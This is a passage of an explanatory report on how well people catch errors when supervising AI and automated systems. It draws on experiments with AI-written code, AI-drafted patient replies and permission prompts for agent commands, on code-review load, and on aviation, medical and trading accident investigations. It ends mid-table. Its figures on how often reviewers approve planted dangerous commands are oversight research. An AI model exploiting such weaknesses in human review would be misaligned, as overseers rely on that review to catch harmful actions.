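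Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the error, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence in those 43 tasks was almost as high as in the tasks where they fixed the error.

People went beyond the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of these the extra checks were too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One program was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

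In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the error. In five of these cases they did not understand what the evidence meant, and in four others they recognised the error but failed to fix it. Two more errors were discovered by other means. A manager who looked only at activity logs would have seen participants running code and asking questions in most of the cases where they missed the error.

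Asking these people to flag outputs more readily would probably not help much, because their confidence was a poor guide to which programs to doubt. Skill seems to matter more. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results support Bainbridge's argument that a supervisor must be able to judge the work, and suggest that practice with the tool does not make up for weak programming skill.

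Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the difference is the time it took to find and fix the error, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped participants catch the errors they missed.

Participants fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first round of the session and 51% in the second, after learning how their earlier programs had done. They didn't check more often in the second round, but they recognised more of the errors. One participant said that failing a task unexpectedly had made them suspect a trap. Feedback is a plausible explanation for the improvement, because it also prevented the decline on Mackworth's clock. But everyone received feedback, so there was no comparison group, and practice may account for some of the improvement.

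Seeing the agent fail seems to have made participants more careful only briefly. When a hidden error came immediately after a program that had failed its tests, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a correct program came in between, they fixed one of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, developers who have just seen the agent make a mistake may return to their usual habits after a single correct result.

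Neither rare errors nor long hours of work can explain the misses. Four of the agent's six programs were wrong at first, two of them in ways the tests did not catch. The difficulty of the error mattered a great deal, as participants fixed 75% of the errors in the refunds program but only 8% of those in another. The 61% miss rate therefore depends on these particular errors, and an employer can't use it to predict how many errors its own staff would miss.

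Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some knew they were skipping checks and thought it sensible when little was at stake, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others noticed only when something went wrong. One had started checking more carefully after the AI cited an article that did not exist. The interviews are too few to show which is more common. A warning might help people who don't notice they have stopped checking, but those who skip checks on purpose need a better reason to do them.

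### Serious errors in drafted messages

Doctors missed a similar share of errors in a simulated message-editing task. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of these on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

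Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot that needed urgent attention. The fourth reassured a parent that a child had a stomach bug when the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 doctors caught this last error.

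At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but no more than 45% sent any given faulty draft unedited. So for every faulty draft, at least four of the 20 doctors changed something but left the error in, like the nurse who tidies up a greeting and overlooks the wrong number of days. An employer can't take a high rate of edits as proof that staff are catching dangerous mistakes.

Biro and colleagues suggest that a vigilance decrement may have played a part, because most of the drafts were safe. But an average over the whole session can't show a decline. The session was also short, at 18 messages, and its error prevalence of 22% was high compared with most vigilance experiments. Trust in the software seems a better explanation. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted its performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

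The simulation can't show how much the drafts contributed to the errors, because all the doctors worked from them. A tired doctor replying without a draft might also mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. The risk specific to AI is that the doctor reads a wrong diagnosis in a fluent draft before thinking of one. Measuring that risk would require some doctors to answer the same messages without drafts.

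In practice, doctors and nurses use few of the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* similarly reports that staff in live trials used few drafts and almost always had to edit the ones they sent. The simulation may overstate how many faulty drafts reach patients, because a doctor at work can ignore a draft and write her own reply.

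That protection takes time. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of the messages never received an answer, and someone had to look at each unwanted draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary detail in drafts can add to the editing. If an employer presses staff to use more of the drafts to save time, their working conditions will resemble those in the simulation.

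### Code review under twice the load

Everyone in these experiments had time to check the output properly, but reviewers at work may not. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief asked in June 2025 for merged pull requests per engineer to double within a year. A colleague normally reviews each pull request, a proposed change to shared code, before it is merged. By April 2026, the company had almost reached its target and was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

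Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The table shows how the share of pull requests receiving each kind of review changed.

| Kind of review | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
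| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled. This looks more like a limit on how many changes a person can review thoroughly than a lapse of attention. When more work arrived, reviewers approved it quickly or the company bypassed them. Some of the fall in human review was deliberate, because the company began letting software approve certain changes.

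A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, so the figures don't show how many changes were approved unread. There is also no sign that reviewers approved AI-written changes more readily than others. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author, all drawing on the same pool of reviewers, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

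The company also had no visible rise in faulty code. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The reviews people stopped doing may rarely have caught anything, or the AI tools may have caught the same faults. But someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Teams that review less thoroughly may also take longer to notice faults.

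This was one company with unlimited access to AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers AI projects at 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub, and its records suggest that a few very productive accounts are responsible for much of the unreviewed code.

 

The 2026 paper finds that in those projects, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for pull requests with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. For accounts that submit unusually large numbers of changes, whether or not they use AI, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Limiting how much each account can submit might therefore raise the review rate more than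 a general rule about AI-written code would.

### Fatigue that workers report

Hallsworth distinguishes too much verification from too little stimulation, and surveys of AI fatigue mostly describe the former. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States for Boston Consulting Group. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced this kind of fatigue, and that people who oversaw several agents were among those most at risk.

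According to *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026), workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Reading and interpreting text from a language model counted as high oversight, while leaving an agent to do administrative tasks did not. Some described a "buzzing" or a mental fog that made them leave their desks, and some said they were making more small mistakes.

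The survey did not count those mistakes, and its other results are also self-reports from a single point in time. People with demanding jobs may check more AI output and also be more tired, without the checking causing the tiredness. The term's definition also includes a cause. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* quotes it as "mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools beyond one's cognitive ...", so workers have to judge why they are tired as well as report that they are.

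The rates by occupation don't follow the amount of formal review very closely. Workers in marketing reported this fatigue most often, at 26%, compared with 18% in software development and about 9% among managers and leaders. Marketing staff may read a lot of generated text, or they may use many tools at once. Respondents said they were more productive with up to three AI tools and less productive with four or more, which suggests that switching between tools could be as tiring as checking their output.

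An employer can reasonably treat the survey as a warning about workload, but can't use it to set the length of a session, because it didn't measure time since the last break or errors caught. Feeling tired may also be a poor indicator of accuracy, since at a moderate pace the baggage screeners' hit rate held steady past the point when they said the work became difficult.

### Changes to the screen and the task

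Reviewers often try to check everything when given a large amount of output. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many began by checking every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses, concentrate on borderline grades, or pick answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark.

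It makes sense for reviewers with limited time to look for typical weaknesses if they know what those are, but picking answers they enjoy helps only if the errors happen to be there. The groups then sketched screens that would explain the system's decisions, clarify the reviewer's duties and let reviewers consult one another. Faas and colleagues did not test whether any of these designs helped people catch more errors, so the changes could make the job more bearable and still leave the same errors in place.

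Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate points of friction, and employers to rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. They argue that long use of AI wears away the skills that supervision requires over months or years, and that a break during a shift would not reverse the loss. They based their proposals on earlier research on automation and did not test them on reviewers. "Friction" also needs a more precise definition, because a permission prompt already interrupts the user and requires a click, and most of Anthropic's testers clicked through it.

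Some researchers have tried cognitive forcing functions, which are prompts or delays that make people consider a problem before or while they receive the AI's advice. For example, the radiologist could be asked to mark suspicious spots before the program's circles appear. This is meant to counter people's tendency, described by Mitchell and colleagues, to agree with an AI decision more often if they see it before forming their own. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who concluded that forcing functions can reduce overreliance on AI, and de Jong and colleagues (2025), who pursued the same aim with partial explanations.

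Those results concern whether people accept wrong advice on a decision. They don't show that a prompt that makes someone think on the first day will still do so after several hundred repetitions. A developer could learn to dismiss a question about a command as automatically as he dismisses the command itself. If the clerk had to type a total before seeing the software's figure, that step would be harder to dismiss, because a careless entry would not match the figure.

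Feedback has the best support among the changes that Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment touched on, although the experiment did not isolate its effect. An employer could give developers feedback by changing the text of some prompts, as the vendor in Anthropic's study did, and telling them immediately when they approve a planted command. If the boost from a visible failure really fades after one correct result, the employer would have to plant commands fairly often.

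Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, telling users what a passed test does not prove. In the refunds example, the screen could show "no test included a refund" instead of showing only that all tests had passed. That would give the reviewer one specific thing to check, and most of the people who missed hidden errors were already willing to check something.

### Session length and error prevalence together

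The three experiments differed in how common errors were and in how long people worked, as well as in almost everything else.

| Experiment | Share of outputs with an error to catch | Errors missed | Change during the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commands | One planted command per session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | 86% | Fewer blocked after many prompts |
| Biro and colleagues, messages | 4 of 18 drafts | About 67% | Not part of the reported totals |
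| Dissanayake and colleagues, code | 2 of 6 programs had hidden errors | 61% | More fixed in the second round, after feedback |

Across the three experiments, people missed the most errors where errors were rarest, as laboratory work on prevalence would predict. But the experiments can't show how much of the difference comes from prevalence, because shell commands, medical messages and Python programs are hard to check for different reasons, and the participants ranged from doctors to beginners in programming.

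None of these studies varied session length and error prevalence in the same experiment. An experiment that varied both could give some testers one dangerous command in every ten prompts and others one in every hundred, then compare their performance early and late in the session. It would have to randomize where the dangerous commands appeared and count how often testers rejected harmless ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands blocked, it would need about 100 testers for each combination of position and prevalence. That is about 400 in all if each tester supplied one result, less than half the number Anthropic had.

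## Accident investigations and the fault in the display

Experiments show how often people miss errors on a given screen, but an employer usually has to deal with a single case in which someone approved a wrong number, and must decide whether to retrain that person or change the screen. Accident investigators have faced this choice since at least the 1940s. They know far more about each failure than an experimenter does, but much less about the times people used the same display without trouble.

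### Pilots who misread their altimeters

From late 1945, psychologists at the American air force's Aero Medical Laboratory asked pilots to describe a mistake they had made, or watched someone else make, in reading an instrument. Fitts and Jones (1947), in *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, analysed 270 of these accounts. In 48 of them, the pilot had misread an instrument that showed one value in several parts, such as an altimeter with three pointers. In 36 of the 48, the pilot misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet, usually believing he was higher than he was. One bomber pilot practising night landings flew his circuit 1,000 feet too low, hit an open field short of the runway, bounced and landed safely.

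The pointer for thousands of feet is the likely cause of the errors of exactly 1,000 feet described in 36 accounts, because carelessness should produce errors of many sizes. Cadets made only 48 of the 270 errors, while pilots in command made 125, and Fitts and Jones concluded that people at every level of experience misread instruments.

They assumed from the start that design causes many so-called pilot errors, so their study illustrates this view better than it tests it. They thought that only a few of the errors had an obvious solution, and they asked for research on better ways to show altitude, which Grether's comparison of nine altimeters then supplied. Nobody faced a penalty, because the accounts were anonymous.

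The three-pointer altimeter stayed in use for decades. According to the textbook *Human Factors in Flight*, NASA thought in 1980 that operators were unlikely to replace it in older aircraft. In 1984 NASA reported another misreading, this time by 10,000 feet.

### The descent near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain in darkness and cloud while descending towards Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the investigation commission's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (French Ministry of Transport and Tourism, 1993), the aircraft had descended at 3,300 feet a minute, about four times the proper rate.

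A pilot could give the autopilot either an angle of descent or a vertical speed. A button switched between the two, and a separate knob set the value. Both appeared in the same small window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "3.3", and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "33", because the window left off the last two zeros. Letters showed which mode was active, but the digits were three times as large. If the captain wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees and the panel was still set to vertical speed, he would have asked for 3,300 feet a minute instead of about 800. The commission thought that someone who had made this mistake could hardly detect it by rereading the number.

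The layout also made the mistake easier to make. A pilot in a hurry could turn the knob and pull it out in one movement to start the descent, and forget to press the separate button.

The commission considered such a mix-up quite probable but could not establish what had happened. The flight recorder did not store the mode, so investigators simulated the descent in both modes and found that vertical speed fitted the recorded data better. This indicates that vertical speed mode was active, but not whether the captain meant to select it. The commission acknowledges in the chapter *Direct Causes of the Accident* that he might instead have dialled the wrong value. It thought a fault in the panel very improbable, although engineers found a panel with such a fault in September 1992.

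The crew had about a minute to notice the problem. The nose pointed down too far, the speed was rising, and the vertical speed reading must have been amber for roughly the last 40 seconds. The captain extended the air brakes 28 seconds before the impact, apparently without asking why the aircraft was speeding up. Both pilots were busy lining up with the runway and had skipped many of the call-outs their manual required. They were also new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours flying it.

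The main flight display did not repeat the target rate, so the pilots could not check it there as they had learned to check other settings. The guidance bars were centred, as they always are when the aircraft follows its instructions, even if those instructions are wrong.

The commission therefore criticised both the crew's cross-checking and the design. It admitted that its judgements about the displays were subjective and that it could not tell whether the layout alone had caused the error. In *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, it asked for the target value to appear on the main flight display and for the panel to show the value unambiguously in ordinary units. According to *Recommendations Concerning the Crew*, the French aviation authority had already warned airlines about confusing the two modes within a month of the crash. The commission penalised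 nobody because its only purpose was to prevent further accidents.

### A four-day infusion in four hours

On 31 July 2006, a 43-year-old woman with cancer went home from a clinic with a portable pump that was meant to give her 5,250 milligrams of the drug fluorouracil over four days. The pump delivered all of it in four hours. According to Medical News Today, the clinic was at the Cross Cancer Institute in Edmonton, Canada, and the woman herself noticed the drug had run out and went back. She died on 22 August.

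The correct setting for the pump was 1.2 millilitres an hour. According to a teaching page, *Example of the infusion pump*, the person who calculated the rate did not divide by the 24 hours in a day and arrived at 28.8. Four days' treatment at the correct rate is 115.2 millilitres, which would run out in four hours at the higher rate.

The pharmacy label also gave the rate per 24 hours. Since 24 × 1.2 is 28.8, the label must have shown 28.8 or something very close to it. Anyone who doubted the calculated rate could have found the same number on the label, with a different unit. A check before the infusion started failed to catch the error. It resembles the probable error near Strasbourg, where the digits were also legible and the mistake was about what they measured.

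The cancer institute asked the Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada, a counterpart of the American body that lists misread doses, to investigate. ISMP Canada's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) identifies 16 factors that contributed to the overdose or made it harder to treat, including the design of the order, the label and the pump. None was enough by itself. The analysis deals with the system, does not try to judge individuals, and leaves out the hospital's name. *Important Findings from an In-depth Analysis of a Medication Incident*, by Dobish, Greenall and Hyland, reports that the provincial cancer board published the analysis in May 2007 so that others could learn from it.

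The cancer institute took the 24-hour rate off the label and added a brightly coloured label with the settings that staff need for the pump. It also made patients stay for an hour after the infusion began, so that a nurse could then check the order and the settings again. At 28.8 millilitres an hour, the patient would by then have received a quarter of the drug, which is a full day's dose. The extra check would therefore have limited the harm, while the new label was meant to prevent the error before the drug started to flow. ISMP Canada also recommended pumps that do not accept an excessive rate. Its report *Improving the safety of ambulatory IV chemotherapy in Canada* (2011) describes the two-year study of similar treatment across the country that followed.

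### Citigroup's mistaken trade

On 2 May 2022, a trader in London at Citigroup Global Markets Limited wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but made an error while typing the order and created a basket worth $444 billion, according to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell the shares in portions over the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. *All fingers and thumbs*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that the day was a public holiday in Britain.

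The basket was about 7,700 times too large. That would be consistent with someone typing its intended value into a field for the number of units, if each unit was worth about $7,700. Extra zeros alone can't explain the error, because they would have multiplied the size by a power of ten.

The trader had a chance to catch the mistake, because the order system produced a long list of warnings. Better Regulation, a service that summarises regulators' decisions, reports that poor design let the trader override pop-ups that showed the amount. The trader presumably still thought it was a $58 million order. The controls behind the screen stopped only parts of the basket and let through $189 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. A simple limit on the whole basket would have been more useful.

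The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 (*Final Notice*, 2024), and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it another £33,880,000 (*Final Notice*, 2024). Citigroup did not dispute the findings and received a 30% discount on each fine for settling, according to the law firm Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch*. The fines covered weaknesses in the firm's systems from April 2018 onwards, so the amounts are not a penalty for this mistake alone. But they show that both regulators held the firm responsible for letting the order through, even though they knew that a trader had typed the wrong figure and dismissed the warnings.

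### Tests for blaming the display

Makers of medical devices used to say "user error" and now mostly say "use error". IEC 62366-1, the international standard on medical device usability, defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a different result from the one the maker intended or the user expected. The term doesn't imply that the user is to blame, because the cause may be a poor match between the person, the display, the task and the surroundings. It excludes device malfunctions and "abnormal use", which is deliberate misuse that the maker could not reasonably have guarded against.

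The Edmonton pump delivered the drug at the rate that staff had set, so the overdose was a use error. The A320's descent would have been a malfunction if the panel had corrupted the captain's entry. Dismissing a warning is deliberate, but Citigroup's order system offered dismissal as an ordinary step and could have been built without that option. Under the medical definition, the dismissal would probably still count as a use error.

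Investigators often apply a substitution test, in which they ask whether someone else with the same training, experience and information would probably have done the same thing in the same position. If so, punishing or replacing the person who made the error won't prevent the next one. ISMP Canada's method assumes that anyone in the same circumstances would have had the same outcome. This assumption may encourage staff to talk openly, but it is not a finding about the staff in Edmonton. ISMP Canada also had an engineer test how people used the pump and the label, which comes closer to a substitution test.

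A company can run the test on its own reviewers. Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command did so on a large scale, and 86% of the testers approved the command, so a manager could hardly single out one of them. But the result does not show that the prompt was badly designed, because a quota that leaves five seconds for each item could also lead almost everyone to approve, and the employer would then be at fault. The result also depends on who counts as comparable. The commission thought the A320's controls were most likely to confuse crews new to the aircraft, so a test with experienced A320 pilots would have been unfair to the two men.

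Repeated errors are better evidence against a display, especially when different people make exactly the same mistake. The Strasbourg commission found two similar incidents in which an alarm had alerted the crew that the aircraft was not in the descent mode they thought. ISMP Canada found seven overdoses like the one in Edmonton, all fatal. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a later one that two pharmacists missed in a double check. It was discovered only when the patient rang to say that her infusion had finished in hours rather than days. Patient Safety Solutions also cites a 2015 Canadian report of a pump that ran at 5 millilitres an hour instead of 1.5 and delivered a seven-day infusion in two days. These later cases involved other hospitals and probably other labels, so they are evidence against the general way of giving this drug more than against any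 single screen.

Investigators can also ask whether a simple change to the display would have prevented the error. Removing a line from a label costs little and doesn't require anyone to be more careful. But even simple changes can have side effects. A limit that no trader can override will sometimes block a genuine order, and some staff may have used the deleted 24-hour rate to check the daily dose.

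The table shows how these three tests apply to the four cases.

| Case | Would a comparable person have done it? | Did others make the same error? | Was there a cheap change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-pointer altimeter | Quite possibly, at any level of experience | Yes, in 36 accounts | Not an obvious one in 1947 |
| Strasbourg | Plausible for a crew new to the aircraft; less clear for the missed signs afterwards | Two similar incidents | Showing the value in full, with its unit |
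| Fluorouracil | ISMP Canada assumed so | Seven similar fatal cases, and more later | Removing the 24-hour rate from the label |
| Citigroup | Plausible for the typing slip; for the warnings, it depends on how often they appeared needlessly | Weak controls since 2018, but no count of similar slips | A limit on the value of the whole basket |

Before the A320 entered service, aviation authorities had tried to separate crew errors caused by design from other crew errors. Observers recorded 81 errors on 50 test flights. They classed 37 as oversight or clumsiness that could happen on any aircraft, and 12 as errors that a change to the procedures or the aircraft would prevent. Most of the rest came from lack of knowledge, alone or combined with clumsiness. In 20 simulator flights they recorded 16 more errors and classed seven as preventable by such a change. They found no confusion about flight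 modes that they could attribute to the new cockpit.

This scheme treats oversight and avoidable error as alternatives, though a single error can be both. Forgetting to press the mode button is an oversight, but a clearer display window might still have prevented its consequences. Investigators who classify the error only as an oversight may therefore fail to examine the window's design.

### Clear warnings that people ignored

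People can ignore a display even when it is clear. Many aircraft carry a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when the aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground. Air Inter had not fitted it to its A320s. The Strasbourg commission describes other accidents in which the alarm sounded early enough for the crews to avoid the ground, but they did not react in time. The crews were sure the alarm was false because it contradicted what they believed about their position.

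This makes it harder to say what would have happened near Strasbourg. In a simulation, the first useful alarm came 18 seconds before impact. Crews took five or six seconds on average to react, and the autopilot needed another seven to stop the descent, so an average crew would have had time. The commission warned that an average can't show what one crew would have done, especially one that had already overlooked the nose-down attitude on a conventional instrument. It concluded that the crew had stopped monitoring that instrument, and it didn't blame the instrument itself.

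A spoken warning about the ground cannot be mistaken for anything else, so the display is clear. But a crew that ignored one does not always fail the substitution test. At one large airline, crews reported about 300 of these alarms and continued the approach after 60% of them. Where false alarms are common, a comparable crew would often continue too, and the people who set the alarm's limits or the airline's rules share the fault. The case against the crew is much stronger where an alarm is nearly always right and the rules require an immediate climb.

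An alarm can be worth keeping even if crews sometimes ignore it. In the five years before the warning system became compulsory, the United States averaged 2.8 accidents a year in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground. Over the next 15 years, it averaged less than one a year. The commission attributes part of this fall to the system, despite its early defects.

### Hindsight, missing totals and faulty memory

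Once an investigator knows that "33" meant 3,300 feet a minute, the window looks obviously misleading and the amber reading looks impossible to miss. Hindsight can therefore make both the designer and the pilot seem more negligent than they were. The Strasbourg commission warned that its understanding after a long investigation might differ greatly from what people knew at the time. Investigators can guard against this by showing the display to people who haven't heard about the accident and asking them what it means. They can also check how often the same warning signs appeared on days without an accident.

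Accident files rarely contain such totals. Fitts and Jones's 36 altimeter errors made up 13% of their accounts, but 13% is not the chance of misreading an altimeter, because nobody counted the correct readings. The aircraft with the most errors was a trainer, the AT-6, with 47. Fitts and Jones thought the number of errors for each aircraft simply reflected how much people flew it. Ignoring that would make the AT-6 seem to have the worst instruments.

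The same problem can make a bad display look safe. In 70 real and simulated flights, the A320's test crews had no mode confusion that observers could attribute to the cockpit. The true rate could still be as high as about 4% of flights, and the surviving documents don't show for certain which modes the crews had used. An airline with many flights a day would soon encounter even a much rarer error, but someone has to report it. In *Operating Context*, its chapter on the background to the crash, the commission described the gathering and sharing of such reports as manifestly inadequate.

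ISMP Canada's set of seven fatal overdoses has the opposite bias. Hospitals and journals are more likely to report a death than an overdose that someone stopped after ten minutes. The cases show that the error recurs, but not how many infusions go wrong or how often a wrong rate kills.

Self-reports are also limited because people can describe only the errors they know about. Fitts and Jones received 524 completed forms, of which only 187 described an error in reading an instrument, a much lower share than for errors in using the controls. They suggested that pilots might make fewer reading errors, or that such errors often go unnoticed or are harder to remember. Pilots who died could not fill in a form. A pilot who flew 1,000 feet too high by mistake may never have found out, which could partly explain why most of the accounts describe pilots who were too low.

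Reviewers of AI output also cannot report misreadings they never noticed. Someone who misreads an invoice total and approves it has no reason to remember the invoice, so a questionnaire about misread figures would mostly collect errors that reviewers caught.

### One approved invoice

Suppose a clerk approves a payment of 124,500 euros for an invoice of 12,450 euros. His screen shows 124500.0, and the invoice is in another window. When the supplier sends the money back, he says he must have read the figure as 12,450.00. This is believable, since 12450.00 and 124500.0 contain the same seven digits in the same order, with the decimal point one place apart. But he already knows the right amount when he reconstructs what he saw. The employer should keep an exact copy of the screen and check the log to see whether he opened the invoice.

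The software made the first error. The clerk's approval was a use error if the screen correctly displayed what the software had extracted. If a bug had made the screen drop a comma or a digit, the display would have malfunctioned.

To run the substitution test, the employer could put the same invoice into the ordinary work of 20 other clerks without telling them which one it was. It could show another 20 clerks a version that adds a comma and the currency to the figure and displays an image of the printed total above it. If 14 of the first 20 approve the wrong amount and only four of the second 20 do, the old screen is largely to blame. With groups this small, 14 out of 20 is consistent with a true share between 46% and 88%, which is imprecise but enough to clear the clerk. If only one of the first 20 approves it, the clerk made a mistake that his colleagues rarely make. Even then, one lapse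 is weak evidence about him, because a careful person who makes such a mistake one time in 20 will eventually make it.

To test for recurrence, an auditor would need to find all the software's out-by-ten errors, including those that clerks corrected. Suppose there were 40 among last year's 60,000 invoices, and clerks approved 26 of them. The review then missed 65% of the errors, although 26 bad payments out of 60,000 sounds like a good record. It also matters who approved the 26. If the approvals are spread over ten clerks in line with their workloads, the screen or the quota is the likely cause. If one clerk handled a tenth of the invoices but approved 15 of the 26, the employer should look more closely at his work and check whether he gets the worst scans.

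The remedy would be cheap here, since it takes little programming and the image of the invoice already exists.

The verdict could change if the clerk had the better screen and clicked through a warning that 124,500 was outside this supplier's usual range. If the warning had appeared on 12,000 invoices that year and only 24 of those amounts were wrong, or one in 500, most clerks would have learned to dismiss it, and the employer should narrow the warning before disciplining anyone. If it had appeared only 30 times and 24 of the amounts were wrong, a clerk who dismissed it without looking at the invoice would have much less excuse. He might still have a reason, such as a recent call from the supplier about an unusually large order, so the employer should ask him before deciding that he ignored the warning.

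## Evidence on second checkers and shared approval

When a reviewer approves an error, employers often respond by requiring a second signature. In a second check, another person repeats the inspection, and the check is independent only if that person hasn't seen the first result. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires two people to verify some biometric identifications separately. A check before the infusion failed to prevent the fluorouracil overdose, but one failure doesn't show how often such checks work.

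### Two nurses and one dose

Nurses in many hospitals must have a colleague check a high-risk medicine before they give it. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) found 13 studies of whether this reduces errors, but only three were of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses carried out the check. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. Nurses carried out the required check for 52% to 97% of doses, depending on the study.

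Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and concluded that there was not enough evidence that double checks reduce errors. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones, in which one nurse tells the other something that may influence her, such as which drug she should find. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices defended selective use of independent checks in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, pointing out that six of the 13 studies had measured only whether nurses did the checks. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that double checks reduce errors.

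In Westbrook and colleagues' *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. According to *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, published by Westbrook's research centre, PCHSS, about 1% of these received an independent check and about 6.5% received an incomplete one or none. The rest, about 92.5%, received a primed check. A hospital that counted completed checks without recording whether they were independent would have seen a compliance rate above 90%.

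Primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with single checks. This result is less certain than the size of the study suggests, because only about 230 of the doses that required a double check did not get a complete one. Only about 36 checks were independent, too few to show whether independent checking helps.

Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports that errors were rarer and less serious when nurses did a double check that the rules did not require. A nurse who asks for an optional check may have a particular doubt, which gives her colleague something to look for. But it may also be that more careful nurses ask for more checks and would make fewer errors anyway.

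The double checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per thousand doses, according to IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors*. An older comparison, described in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per thousand doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. If both sets of figures applied to the same ward, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. The researchers behind the older comparison doubted that the difference mattered clinically, but 124 hours might be justified for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

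Simulations show some ways these checks fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that staff could still have corrected at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, nurses had checked the step containing the error without noticing it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, which tested how hospital staff handle opioids, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. Staff in a simulated emergency have less time than a clerk checking an invoice, but a clerk with a quota might also skip items.

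### Two checkers who each miss one error in ten

If two people each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, together they will miss 1%. Engineers use the same calculation for duplicate parts in a machine, but it often fails for people because the second person may rely on the first.

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980 draft) sets out a method for estimating human error in American nuclear power stations. The final version, issued in 1983, assumes that a person checking someone else's routine work misses an error 10% of the time with written instructions and 20% of the time without them. It assumes that a second checker misses an error 50% of the time.

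The handbook also has formulas for how one person's failure affects the next person's chance of failing. N is the chance that the second checker would miss an error if the first had no influence. The table shows the chance that the second checker misses an error the first has already missed, and how often both miss an error if each alone would miss 10% of errors.

| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate after a first miss | When N is 10% | Errors that both miss |
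|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
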